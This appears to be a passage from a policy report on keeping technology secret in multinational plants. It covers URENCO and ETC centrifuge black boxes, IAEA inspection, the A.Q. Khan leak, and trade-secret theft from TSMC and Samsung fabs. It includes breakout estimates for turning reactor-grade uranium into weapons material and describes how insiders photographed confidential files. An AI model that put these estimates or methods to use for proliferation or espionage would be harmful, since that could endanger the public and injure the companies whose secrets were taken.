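If the data is new, the Europeans cannot receive it without a separate agreement under American law. The governments considered this a remote possibility. But the requirement limits the Cardiff rule on improvements, since a discovery at an American plant might be useful to ETC precisely because it was new to Europe.

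### Who installs and repairs the centrifuges

According to Glaser, the company that supplies the technology does the final assembly at the enrichment plant, and the centrifuges need no maintenance afterwards. This makes the black box much easier to keep closed, because the plant's own technicians have no routine reason to open the outer casing that holds the rotor, its bearings and the parts that guide the gas.

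The separation is incomplete. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in which ETC has shared limited classified information with people who build a plant's centrifuges and with safety regulators. In the United States, a small number of people at URENCO's American subsidiary and at the NRC have received some design information. ETC divides up this information so that recipients do not see the whole design.

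Information can also flow from American plants to the European companies. The Treaty of Paris refers to staff of ETC, URENCO or Areva who provide technical support at those plants, and it acknowledges that their presence limits how well anyone can screen the data they see.

None of the treaties specifies who removes a centrifuge that has failed. A failed machine is still classified and may reveal more than a working one if its casing has cracked, so ETC or staff with clearance presumably remove it. Even a plant whose machines need no maintenance depends on ETC, the only source of replacement centrifuges.

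### Inspecting a plant without learning its design

International inspectors have to find out whether a plant is secretly making weapons-grade uranium, but they should not learn how its centrifuges work. The IAEA group explains that owners want to protect trade secrets, and that inspection agencies also prefer to keep their own staff from learning anything that could help someone build a centrifuge.

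At plants that enrich uranium to no more than 5%, inspectors do much of their work outside the cascade halls. They measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant and compare it with the operator's records to check whether any is missing. Inside the halls, they look for signs that the operator has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

Inspectors enter the centrifuge halls under "limited frequency unannounced access". They come at short notice and can look around, measure radiation, test the uranium in the pipes from outside, and apply or check seals. They also take samples of microscopic particles. If a plant has declared only 5% enrichment, a particle of much more highly enriched uranium is evidence that something is wrong. Inspectors can therefore learn what the plant has been producing without seeing inside a centrifuge.

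Short-notice inspections are important because a centrifuge plant holds little uranium at any time and its operator can quickly change what it makes. If inspectors announced every visit weeks ahead, the operator might be able to control what they found.

Inspections have two serious gaps. First, nuclear-weapon states can offer their plants for inspection, but the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect within its budget. Glaser expected it to select very few, if any, of the large new plants in these countries. The Treaty of Cardiff requires IAEA safeguards at French plants that use ETC's technology, while the Treaty of Paris only obliges the United States to make its plants eligible for them. Second, inspectors at a declared plant cannot tell whether someone has copied its centrifuges and installed them in a secret plant. Glaser knew of no practical way to detect such a plant, which makes it more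 important to keep the design secret.

### How much a black box can hide

Glaser judged the black box a workable way to share the use of centrifuges without spreading knowledge that would help a country make them. But he also found that an operator would learn quite a lot:

| What the operator could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|
| How fast the rotors spin | The design of the rotor, bearings and internal parts |
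| How much gas each centrifuge takes and how well it separates it | How ETC makes the parts |
| How much uranium each machine holds | How precisely the parts have to fit |
| Most of the principles of cascade design | |
| How to run a modern plant | |

Technology owners treat all the machine data in the left-hand column as proprietary. The data would help a competitor judge how good ETC's centrifuges are and give a country with its own programme a target, but would not show that country how to make a rotor that survives at such speeds.

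An owner who looked inside a centrifuge would learn some of its design, but Glaser argues that they would not see the manufacturing techniques and tolerances that make an advanced machine reliable. His survey of centrifuge programmes supports this view. The programmes took about fifteen to twenty years to get from the start of research to a working pilot plant, and outside help apparently shortened the research by only a few years. He warned, however, that better commercial machine tools and software might be making the task easier.

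There is little practical evidence that black boxes work. By 2009, ETC had supplied or was supplying plants in France and the United States, and Russia had exported small centrifuge plants to China. All the recipients already had nuclear weapons and were on good terms with their suppliers, so they had little reason to break open a centrifuge to learn how to make a bomb, although they might have had commercial reasons to open one. Nobody had tried the arrangement with a country that badly wanted the technology and could not get it elsewhere.

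A 2007 German proposal would have been a harder test. Several states would have owned an enrichment plant on land a host country ceded to IAEA control. None could have held a majority, the host would not have been an owner, and an existing supplier would have provided the centrifuges as black boxes. Glaser liked the idea but doubted that suppliers would help create a competitor or risk their trade secrets with unfamiliar partners. The world also had enough enrichment capacity, so there was little commercial reason to build the plant.

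### If the host seizes the plant

A black box can stop a host from copying centrifuges but not from using the ones it already has. The IAEA group called this danger "breakout", in which the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control. Glaser notes that nothing would physically prevent a state from nationalising a multinational plant on its territory.

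The quickest way to make weapons material would be to feed the plant's reactor-grade uranium back through the same cascades. This takes only days to begin and requires no knowledge of what is inside the centrifuges. Connecting the machines into longer cascades would be more efficient but could take several weeks.

Glaser estimates that a plant large enough for just one reactor could turn reactor-grade uranium into material for four bombs in a little more than a week. Holdren's figures give about two weeks for a plant of 146,000 SWU a year, because four bombs take 5,800 SWU at 58 SWU per kilogram and 25 kilograms per bomb. Either estimate leaves other governments very little time to respond. The IAEA group allowed a few months for one bomb, but it seems to have assumed a much smaller plant.

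The centrifuges need no maintenance, which protects their design but would also let the host keep running them without ETC's technicians. Over a longer period, the host could not replace machines that failed or build another plant of the same kind. It could take centrifuges apart and study them, but by Glaser's argument this would reveal little about how to manufacture them. The black box is therefore a stronger barrier to a long weapons programme than to a quick one.

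Foreign staff might deter a host from trying, because they would notice unusual activity and the host would have to remove them openly. The response of other countries also matters. Most states with enrichment plants in 2009 had nuclear weapons or were military allies of the United States, and Glaser found it hard to imagine the international community using force against them.

### Which partners each arrangement suits

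The IAEA group concluded that URENCO's model suits partners that have already developed their own know-how, and that Eurodif's is better when most of them have not. URENCO's founders already had centrifuge programmes, so pooling their technology improved what each could do without giving any new country the ability to enrich uranium. If Eurodif had shared its barrier technology with its partners, four more countries might have gained that ability.

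This is good advice for preventing the spread of technology, but a state without know-how may join a venture because it wants to acquire some. The Eurodif model offers such a state little beyond uranium and a financial stake. The group recognised that the model might appeal only to states content with a reliable supply.

Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk, set up in the late 2000s, is stricter still. Foreign members could together own up to 49% of a company that stores uranium and prepares it for shipment. The enrichment plant next door, which contained the centrifuges, remained entirely Russian-owned.

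The black box suits partners that want to run a modern plant themselves and can accept not knowing how to build its machines. The group's comparison leaves out such partners. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and long experience of diffusion, so secrecy at their plants mainly protected ETC's commercial advantage and reduced the risk of leaks to others.

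## How centrifuge designs reached Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to URENCO in the early 1970s. He handled papers on a German centrifuge, which were in the Netherlands because URENCO's three partners shared their technology. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and soon took charge of its effort to enrich uranium for weapons. West Germany lost secrets through a man whom only the Dutch had vetted.

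### Khan's job and what it let him see

Khan studied in West Berlin and Delft and took a doctorate at Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory owned by the engineering group VMF-Stork. FDO did research for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in URENCO. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan visited the enrichment site at Almelo within a week of joining. His employers agreed to the visit although he had no clearance for the site, and he went back many times.

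The security check on Khan was slight. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the Dutch parliament's intelligence committee, gives the government's explanation. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had rated the post as low in sensitivity because Khan's studies of metals were not supposed to bring him into contact with vital information, so the BVD, then the domestic security service, ran a simple administrative check. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that Khan just filled out a questionnaire, in which he claimed he would soon become a Dutch citizen.

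His work soon went beyond what this check covered. *Part 1*, a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes a misunderstanding in which Khan received secret URENCO documents although he was cleared only for "restricted" ones, a much lower grade. But the same file also records that he was cleared for secret papers. The most likely explanation is that the Dutch raised his clearance to fit work he was already doing.

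In the autumn of 1974 Khan spent 16 days at Almelo translating papers on a German centrifuge that the partners planned to make there. Laufer writes that nobody supervised him. He also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and somebody saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area.

FDO needed English versions of reports on how to manufacture certain parts, and Khan offered to have his wife translate them, according to a secret Dutch report of July 1979 quoted in VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a release from a Dutch radio programme. FDO accepted, and Khan took home reports classified as high as "confidential".

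India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. According to Laufer's chronology, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that September to offer his services. If the dates are right, he probably made the offer before he saw the German papers.

### Removal, departure and shopping

The first known warning came from Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer. According to the Dutch interior ministry's memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year to report his suspicions about a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

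In October 1975 FDO took Khan off centrifuge work at the urging of a security officer from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, but kept him on staff. On 15 December he went to Pakistan, officially on leave, and did not return.

Pakistan was already buying centrifuge equipment. In August a physicist at its embassy in Belgium had asked a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. In 1976 a firm in Tilburg, Van Doorne's Transmissie, supplied 6,200 steel tubes. A US embassy cable in the National Security Archive relays a student newspaper's report that the firm had no export licence for them. Khan visited the factory. He could still travel to the Netherlands because, according to *Part 1*, the Dutch did not grasp how serious his actions were until 1979.

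He also kept asking for secrets, and in mid-1977 he wrote to Veerman for photographs of classified items. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the BVD that a director had said the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, and had suggested burning it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority eventually concluded that his dismissal was probably connected with his warnings.

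### Five safeguards that failed

| Safeguard | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of outsiders | The Joint Committee agrees before a citizen of a fourth country works on the project | Nobody told the committee about Khan, and a security officer had to retire over the omission |
| Vetting | The check fits the secrets a person will see | The BVD checked Khan for a job of low sensitivity, and he then worked on secret papers |
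| Need to know | Staff see only what their own work requires | A metallurgist translated details of a German machine and walked around the production area |
| Supervision of contractors | The client makes sure that a contractor follows the rules | FDO let Khan take classified reports home and visit a site he had no clearance for |
| Warning to partners | The Dutch tell Britain and West Germany as soon as they have serious doubts | Khan lost his centrifuge work in 1975, and the Joint Committee discussed him in June 1979 |

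The Dutch had divided responsibility in a way that made such failures easier. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was in charge of protecting the centrifuge project, while the interior ministry, through the BVD, was responsible for the quality of the checks. Members of the parliamentary committee complained that they could not find such a sharp division in the decree governing the security services. The minister replied that it was in a separate instruction from 1949.

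According to *Part 1*, another weakness was that officials assumed anyone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for making weapons-grade uranium, although the clearance system had a different purpose. A check that found nothing against Khan could not show whether he would help his own country build centrifuges. His nationality did not raise concern either, possibly because Pakistan did not look like a proliferation risk at the time.

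### How one partner's lapse exposed another's design

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed on common security rules, but each applied them on its own territory, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1979). The Germans could not inspect FDO or decide who worked there. They could veto citizens of other countries, but only if the Dutch told them that such a person had joined the project.

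Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that two partners each run a 5% risk of a serious leak over ten years, that a careless third partner runs a 30% risk, and that the risks are independent. If all three hold the same secrets, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70) = 37%.

The chance would still be 30% if the two careful partners made their own security perfect, but it would fall to 14% if the careless partner matched the other two at 5%. The careful partners would therefore gain more from raising the third's standards than from improving their own, but they have the least authority over the third. France avoided this problem at Eurodif by not giving its partners the key technology.

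The Dutch warning came late, which made the damage harder to contain. When the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain, Margaret Thatcher did not dispute the figure and replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). With an earlier warning, Britain and West Germany could have alerted their own manufacturers to Pakistani orders during those years. According to the 1979 German television report by Ernst Martin that exposed the case, a German firm helped Pakistan buy inverters from the British company Emerson Electric. Pakistan's embassy said they were for a textile mill.

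Thatcher raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister in December 1979. She declined to set up a joint British and German inquiry into the delay (Hansard 1979), so the Dutch government carried out the only full investigation.

### What is still in dispute

#### Whether the Dutch suspected Khan before 1975

Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked about technical matters outside his work. But the British file contains no incident before 1975 and no grounds for thinking he was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. The Dutch interior minister also gave parliament 1975 as the starting date.

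The later date has better support, since it comes from official records made in 1979, while Laufer was writing more than twenty-five years afterwards. But Dutch officials had a reason to prefer the later date, because they could hardly have explained why Khan was translating German secrets in 1974 if they had suspected him from the beginning.

Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Laufer writes that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Dutch justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, knew of no source that confirmed American involvement. If Lubbers remembered correctly, the Dutch knowingly let Khan leave, which would be worse for their partners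 than carelessness.

#### Whether the inquiry proved theft

The version of the Khan inquiry's report that the Dutch government published in 1980 found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken secret information or passed it to a foreign power. The inquiry did think it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him, and that this had saved considerable time in setting up a pilot plant. *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a page on the Dutch nuclear history site Kernenergie in Nederland, quotes these findings.

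The parliamentary committee had already objected that the investigators were civil servants looking for mistakes by other civil servants. It would have preferred independent outsiders.

According to Laufer, Khan left with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly a hundred suppliers. In a Tweede Kamer debate in January 2006, the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, said he thought Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only knowledge of URENCO's suppliers and contacts with them. Brinkhorst's version is hard to believe in full, because centrifuges based on URENCO's designs later turned up in Iran and Libya, and a list of suppliers cannot explain that. Khan could still have obtained the designs without stealing an original drawing, since he had a writing pad, weeks with the documents, papers at home and former colleagues he could ask for more.

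#### Whether he took newer designs

For years, the Dutch government maintained that Khan had known only outdated technology. VPRO Argos challenged this in 2005 with the secret report of July 1979. The report's main text concluded only that he might have seen drawings of the 4M, then URENCO's most modern Dutch design, but an appendix listed jobs he had done for the 4M, including translating reports from 1975 onwards. The version that parliament received in 1980 did not mention the 4M.

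The appendix makes it nearly certain that Khan had access to some 4M information. It is less clear whether Pakistan used it. Mark Hibbs, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on URENCO's sale, concluded from evidence in Iran and Libya that know-how from the 4M had reached both countries through Pakistan. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, cites experts who say parts of Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, resembled the 4M. Laufer instead traces the P-1 to an earlier German design. Both accounts may be partly right, because Khan had worked with papers on Dutch and German machines and could have combined the designs.

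### A conviction that did not last

Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation in February 1981. They issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not have extradited Khan. On 14 November 1983, a court in Amsterdam convicted him of nuclear espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison.

An appeal court overturned the conviction because the summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living. Laufer dates the reversal to 1985, while Donner told parliament it happened in 1983. The later year is more plausible because the first judgment came only six weeks before the end of 1983.

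The ruling did not affect the evidence against Khan, and prosecutors could have tried again, but they closed the case in 1986. Donner defended the decision, arguing that a second trial would have met the same obstacles because nobody knew where to deliver a summons and Pakistan would still not hand Khan over. An opposition MP, Krista van Velzen, objected that Khan had visited the Netherlands several times since, sometimes with permission.

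A new trial became impossible once the time limit for prosecution had passed. The court's file has also disappeared. Archive inspectors thought staff had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

By the mid-1980s Khan was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed and had begun to sell the surplus. He used many of the same channels he had built to import parts. Laufer gives this picture of the customers:

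| Country | What it received | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies, from about 1989 to 1995 | Iran admitted receiving drawings and parts from middlemen; the quantities are reported estimates |
| Libya | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more from 1997, and two advanced models in 2000 | Strong, because Libya opened its programme to inspectors in 2003 |
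| North Korea | Possibly old centrifuges, drawings and technical data, from about 1997 | Weak; the dates and contents are uncertain |

The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* attributes the account of Iran's admission to diplomats. It also reports that two Dutch ministers told parliament in January 2004 that North Korea and Libya, too, appeared to have URENCO's type of technology. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February. Pakistan's president pardoned him soon afterwards, and the government maintained that he had acted without its knowledge.

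By then the Netherlands had no influence over where the designs went. URENCO's governments could refuse an export or suspend a customer, but they had no agreement with Khan to enforce. A leak to one country can give others access if that country is willing to sell the information or cannot control the people who hold it.

### What the designs were worth

Khan began centrifuge work in Pakistan in 1976 and received his own laboratory that July. His team first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands. Pakistan did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s, so building and running a plant on that scale took much longer than getting the first centrifuges to work.

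The supplier list may have been as valuable as the drawings. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, thought it was perhaps more important, and Khan credited his long stay in Europe and his knowledge of its manufacturers. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment calls him "a brilliant shopper, trade expediter and salesman, not a great technologist". A new programme normally has to find out by trial and error which materials work and who can make them, but Khan could order from companies that had already solved those problems for URENCO. The delivery of 6,200 tubes in 1976 suggests that Pakistan was preparing for a large plant two years before it had enriched any uranium.

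Khan's own experience was a third advantage. He had spent more than three years working on the metals that centrifuges need, and the reports he took home dealt with manufacturing. Glaser's 2009 study found that someone who opened a finished centrifuge would not learn how to make its parts reliably. Khan had worked where engineers were solving that problem, so he probably knew things he could not have learned from a machine or a drawing.

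Libya bought centrifuge designs and machines but, unlike Pakistan, did not have a workforce that could build and run them. It received complete centrifuges in 1997 and paid Khan's network more than $100 million, but diplomats described its programme as still in its early stages when inspectors arrived six years later. Libya was also still waiting for many of the parts it had ordered, and its government may have pursued the project less urgently than Pakistan's.

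#### The argument that Pakistan did not need the leak

The physicist Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, published in *International Security*, that secrecy matters much less than people assume. From the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, he concludes that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. According to MIT News, he found that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes.

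Engineers had described early centrifuges in public patents and reports before governments tightened secrecy. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on centrifuges because the United States was pressing other countries not to help it extract plutonium, the other route to a bomb. Pakistan would probably have started a centrifuge programme even if Khan had stayed in Amsterdam.

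Even the German partner's managing director thought secrecy could only delay other countries. When Martin asked him in 1979 whether a country could buy its way to an enrichment plant, he answered that any country able to build a car could develop at least a primitive centrifuge, and that shopping abroad for parts was "only a time factor".

Anyone who gives that answer concedes the other side's main point, which is that Pakistan gained time. The programmes in Glaser's survey took fifteen to twenty years from the start of research to a working pilot plant. Pakistan had material for a weapon about ten years after Khan's return. The leak explains only part of the difference, since Pakistan also gave the work high priority and bought heavily abroad, but those purchases relied on what Khan had learned at FDO.

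Kemp's argument also concerns a basic machine, whereas Khan brought home knowledge of more advanced ones. The leak probably saved Pakistan several years and gave it better centrifuges than it would at first have designed alone. It also gave Khan something to sell. Kemp is more convincing about the long run, in which a determined state can eventually build centrifuges without stolen designs. Kemp concludes that governments may need to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, because controlling the technology is no longer enough.

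### What changed afterwards

The Joint Committee agreed in June 1979 to review URENCO's security procedures, including its arrangements with subcontractors. The Dutch government also prepared a new list of nuclear goods that needed an export licence, and planned to add technical documents to it (Hansard (1980)).

Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that security at URENCO was now much stronger. He also pointed out that export law had changed in the 1990s to let European officials demand a licence for goods not on any control list if they have reason to suspect the buyer. Under such a rule, an official who doubted the story about a textile mill could have stopped the inverters without proving that they were on a list.

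Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan, kept supplying him for decades despite being convicted more than once. The Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory*, a study of Slebos's dealings, describes a network that drew on perhaps a thousand companies. In December 2005 a Dutch court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000. The charges were export offences because Dutch law had no separate crime of helping another country build a nuclear weapon.

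### Would a black box have stopped Khan?

The later black-box arrangement would not have kept centrifuge designs from Khan, because it hides the technology from the companies and countries that use the machines, and he worked for a firm that helped develop them. Today his employer would be ETC or one of its contractors, and people who design or make centrifuge parts have to know how they work.

The move to ETC does help in other ways. An enrichment company no longer needs manufacturing papers at its plants, so fewer people have a reason to handle them. The Treaty of Cardiff also requires all four governments to consent before a citizen of any other country sees classified information. It requires prompt warning of a suspected leak as well, which the Dutch did not give in 1975.

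But the partners already required joint approval when Khan joined FDO, and the Dutch gave him access without it. Stricter wording would have made no difference unless somebody outside the Netherlands had checked who was working there. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, each country still clears its own people and investigates its own breaches, so the partners still rely on one another's security services. Combining the technology in one company has also increased the damage a breach could do, since a well-placed employee could now see the work of all the founding countries without waiting for a translation job.

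## Whether a jointly owned fab could protect its process secrets

A joint fab could hide its process from most of its owners, because an owner can take delivery of chips without knowing how the plant makes them, but it could not hide the process from its engineers. The people who run an enrichment plant need not know how to build a centrifuge, because it leaves the factory sealed and spins for years. A fab's machines, however, keep drifting out of adjustment, and the engineers who correct them have to know the right settings. In the best-documented thefts of chip secrets, engineers rather than shareholders took the material.

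### What there is to protect

Criminal trials in South Korea have revealed the contents of a fab's most important document, which Samsung calls a process recipe plan. The plan stolen from Samsung was for 18-nanometre DRAM, the memory in which computers and AI accelerators hold the data they are working on. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a list of about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* mentions gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to pattern the chip. According to prosecutors, the steps took five years to develop.

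A fab also has other secrets, and different people need them:

| Secret | Who has to handle it |
|---|---|
| Order of the process steps | The engineers who fit the steps together into one process |
| Tool settings for each step | Process engineers, and suppliers' engineers for their own machines |
| Measurements, defect and yield data | Yield engineers, suppliers when a machine is at fault, and customers for their own chips |
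| Customers' designs | The customer, the makers of the masks that carry the pattern, and engineers who trace faults in that chip |

Operators can work with very little knowledge of the process. In a modern fab, overhead carriers bring the wafers to each machine and a central computer loads the settings, so an operator can respond to an alarm without seeing the recipe. Customers do not need the recipe either, because they get a design kit that describes how the fab's transistors behave and how closely a designer may pack them, but not how to make them. Owners need accounts, delivery figures and enough technical advice to judge the next investment.

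Equipment suppliers are the hardest outsiders to exclude because their engineers install and repair the machines and tune them to each fab's requirements. The suppliers also sell to the fab's competitors.

### Three ways to hold the process

URENCO's founders shared their technology, France kept Eurodif's to itself, and ETC now supplies centrifuges that their owners may not open. For a fab, the equivalents would work roughly like this:

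| Arrangement | Who could copy the process | Who could check the operator's claims |
|---|---|---|
| All partners share the process | Every partner with engineers and suitable machines | Every partner |
| One operator keeps the process and the partners receive wafers | The operator | Partners can test their own chips, but need an outside expert for the rest |
| A separate technology company installs and runs the process | The technology company and any plant staff it trains | Only an outside expert, because no owner knows the process |

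#### Partners that share everything

Intel and Micron developed flash memory using a shared process at IM Flash, their joint venture from 2006 to 2019. Each had engineers who understood the technology well enough to judge claims about costs or yields. When the companies separated, Micron kept the fab in Utah and Intel continued making flash elsewhere. Intel later sold its flash business to SK hynix, a Korean competitor of Micron's. Knowledge from a joint project can thus reach a rival legally when one partner sells its business, unless the founding agreement gives the other partners a say in the sale.

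Kioxia, formerly part of Toshiba, and the American company SanDisk still develop flash memory together and share the output of fabs that Kioxia runs in Japan. Their partnership suffered a leak much like Khan's. In 2008 a SanDisk engineer at the joint site in Yokkaichi copied Toshiba's research data, which he could reach because the two companies worked on one site. He then went to work for the company that is now SK hynix. Japanese police arrested him in 2014. A Tokyo court sentenced him to five years in prison, and SK hynix paid Toshiba $278 million to settle its claim. The partners have since extended their agreements, so they evidently considered the risk worth taking.

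#### One operator

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has chosen the opposite arrangement for its joint fabs abroad. It is the majority owner and operator of ESMC, which it is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, and of JASM in Kumamoto, Japan, where its partners are Sony, Denso and Toyota. Most of the partners want a nearby source of chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. TSMC supplies the process, and the ventures' announcements include no promise that the partners will have access to its recipes.

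These partners can still check a good deal, because they know how many wafers they ordered, can test every chip that comes back, and can see the venture's accounts. Suppose TSMC told them that the yield of a chip had fallen from 80% to 60%, which would raise the cost of each good chip by a third. The partner that ordered the chip could confirm the fall by counting the working chips. But it could not tell whether a worn machine, a poor recipe or careless management had caused the fall, or whether TSMC's proposed remedy was worth the money. Eurodif's minority shareholders had the same difficulty judging France's plan to replace their plant.

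TSMC's process secrets are also less protected from its partners than JASM's ownership suggests. JASM's early staffing plans included about 200 people on loan from Sony and about 320 from TSMC. Sony employees who work on production planning may learn nothing about the process, but those who work on defects have to learn some of it, and they will eventually take that knowledge back to Sony.

Dresden and Kumamoto are an easy test of the arrangement, because TSMC first equipped both for processes several generations behind its best. A leading competitor would learn little from a leak at either. A fab for AI accelerators would need a recent process, so the partners would be asking the operator to risk far more valuable secrets outside its home country.

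#### A separate technology company

No joint fab works quite like ETC. The nearest case is Rapidus, a Japanese company with state backing that plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. IBM, which sold its own fabs in 2015, developed the underlying technology and agreed in December 2022 to help Rapidus bring it into production. As with centrifuges, one company owns the technology and another owns the plant. But Rapidus joined in developing the process, rather than running a closed one installed by IBM. It sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to work on the process with IBM's staff and bring it back to Japan.

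Rapidus wants to become a chipmaker in its own right, so it had good reason to ask for know-how as well as equipment. States that wanted only chips could ask a technology company to keep the process to itself. The company would then have to station its own engineers in the fab permanently and would in effect be the operator. The fab would differ from TSMC's in Dresden mainly because no shareholder would control it. That might reassure partners who feared that one of them would exploit the rest, but none of them would learn the process.

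IBM's earlier partnerships also led to a dispute over who could share the technology the partners had developed. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over IBM's fabs, sued in 2023, alleging that IBM had given jointly developed secrets to Intel and Rapidus. IBM rejected the claim, and the two settled in January 2025 without publishing the terms. A joint fab's founding agreement would need to specify who owns improvements made at the plant, as the Treaty of Cardiff does for centrifuges.

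### Why a fab cannot run sealed

A simple calculation shows how much attention a fab needs. Suppose a chip goes through 600 steps, each with the same small, independent chance of ruining it.

If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time: 0.9999^600 = 94% yield

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time: 0.999^600 = 55% yield

Real faults are not independent and some steps are much harder than others. Even so, a deterioration too small to notice at any single machine can ruin nearly half the output if it affects every machine. Engineers therefore measure wafers throughout the process, trace each drift to its cause and correct the settings. They also have to restore the process whenever someone cleans a machine or replaces a part.

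This work takes many people, and each one adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access to important secrets has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in any year. Over five years, a plant with 50 such people would have a 2.5% chance of at least one leak, and a plant with 1,000 would have a 39% chance. The fab can reduce the damage from a leak by showing each engineer only a few steps. But a fault at one step often appears only many steps later, so some engineers need to know about many more of them.

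The need for constant adjustment gives the partners in a fab more protection against seizure by the host state than the owners of an enrichment plant have. A host could run a seized centrifuge plant for a long time without its supplier, but a seized fab would need spare parts, pure chemicals, software and the suppliers' engineers, and its yield would probably fall soon after the engineers left. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, can reportedly disable them remotely. The host would keep whatever its citizens had learned at the plant, but it could not rely on the fab to keep producing chips.

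### How secrets have left fabs

#### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming had worked in a yield department at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with machines. He asked former colleagues for information on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which was then in development. The news site Domino Theory draws on the court's summary of what followed:

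- In August 2023, an engineer opened a secret file on his work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and let Chen photograph the screen.
- From May 2024, another employee borrowed the password of an unsuspecting colleague and sent Chen pictures of files. Some concerned the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre.
- In May 2025, an engineer logged in to TSMC's files from his home and let Chen take a picture.

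Chen obtained more than ten confidential TSMC files in this way, according to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news item. According to the indictment, he wanted to adjust Tokyo Electron's etching machines to meet TSMC's requirements. If the machines performed better, TSMC would buy more of them. But Tokyo Electron also sells to TSMC's competitors, and what a supplier learns about one customer's process could help it serve another.

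In August 2025, about two years after the first photographs, TSMC said it had noticed unauthorised activity during routine monitoring. Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people. Fortune (2025) described Tokyo Electron as struggling to contain the consequences for its relations with one of its most important customers and with the governments in Tokyo and Taipei. A joint fab would probably face similar diplomatic trouble, since its suppliers would come from several countries, perhaps including some of its members.

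On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the three TSMC employees to six, three and two years. In the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act, the court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million, about US$4.8 million, but suspended the fine for three years (Taipei Times, 2026). The company maintained that no confidential data had leaked, according to the trade journalist Chen in *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*. On 30 July Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees, which made their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

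The judge thought Chen had exploited his relationships with former colleagues, according to the American broadcaster WOKV. None of these men had to break into TSMC's systems. Keeping TSMC's partners or shareholders away from the process would not have prevented the leak, because the secrets went from employees to a supplier.

#### Samsung and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started in Hefei, China, in 2016 to make DRAM. A former Samsung employee named Jeon, who joined that year, testified that the company lacked basic laboratories and never intended to do its own research, TechSpot reported. Prosecutors say CXMT had a written plan to obtain Samsung's recipe in September 2016, hire key engineers in October 2016, complete development in July 2017 and start production at 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written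 roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*.

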